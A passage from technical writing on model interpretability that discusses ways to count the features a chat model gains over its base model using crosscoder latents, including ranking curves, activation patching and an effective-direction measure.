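A curve can show the count at every cut-off, with a band for the variation between seeds. Separate curves for decoder length and Latent Scaling are useful because the two can rank latents very differently. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found only limited agreement between the decoder-length ranking and the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios. Agreement was better in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where the decoder-length score correlated at 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. If the curves for two models cross, as the Latent Scaling counts for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B do, which model gained more features depends on the cut-off.

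Another option is to weight latents by their effect on the model's output. In the patching test, the researcher can add latents to the base activations in order of rank, measure how much of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions this closes, and report how many latents it takes to close half as much as the whole dictionary does. For Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, the whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap over the early response tokens, so half is 39%. The top 1,588 latents closed 50%, so the count is probably below 1,588. A weak latent just past the cut-off hardly affects this count. The count does depend on the ranking, and adding up each latent's separate effect would not give the same result, because their effects can overlap.

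A third approach counts directions instead of latents. For $N$ chat-only latents, a simple measure is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N^2}{\sum_i \sum_j \cos^2\left(d_i^{\text{chat}}, d_j^{\text{chat}}\right)}$$

The measure equals $N$ if all the decoder vectors are perpendicular and 1 if they are all parallel. The five refusal latents in the earlier splitting example have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.8, so they count as 1.4 directions. In the earlier example where two seeds found different vectors in the same three-dimensional space, the measure is 3 for both runs. Gerasimov and colleagues use a related quantity, effective rank, to compare stable and unstable latents.

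This measure suits short lists. The 134 latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder would score about 127 if they pointed in random directions, so a much lower score would indicate overlap. The 3,176 latents of the L1 crosscoder would score only about 1,340 even if they pointed in random directions, because Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions. The measure can also hide useful distinctions. Someone who wants to switch off one kind of refusal and keep the other four needs the five separate latents, even if together they score little more than 1.
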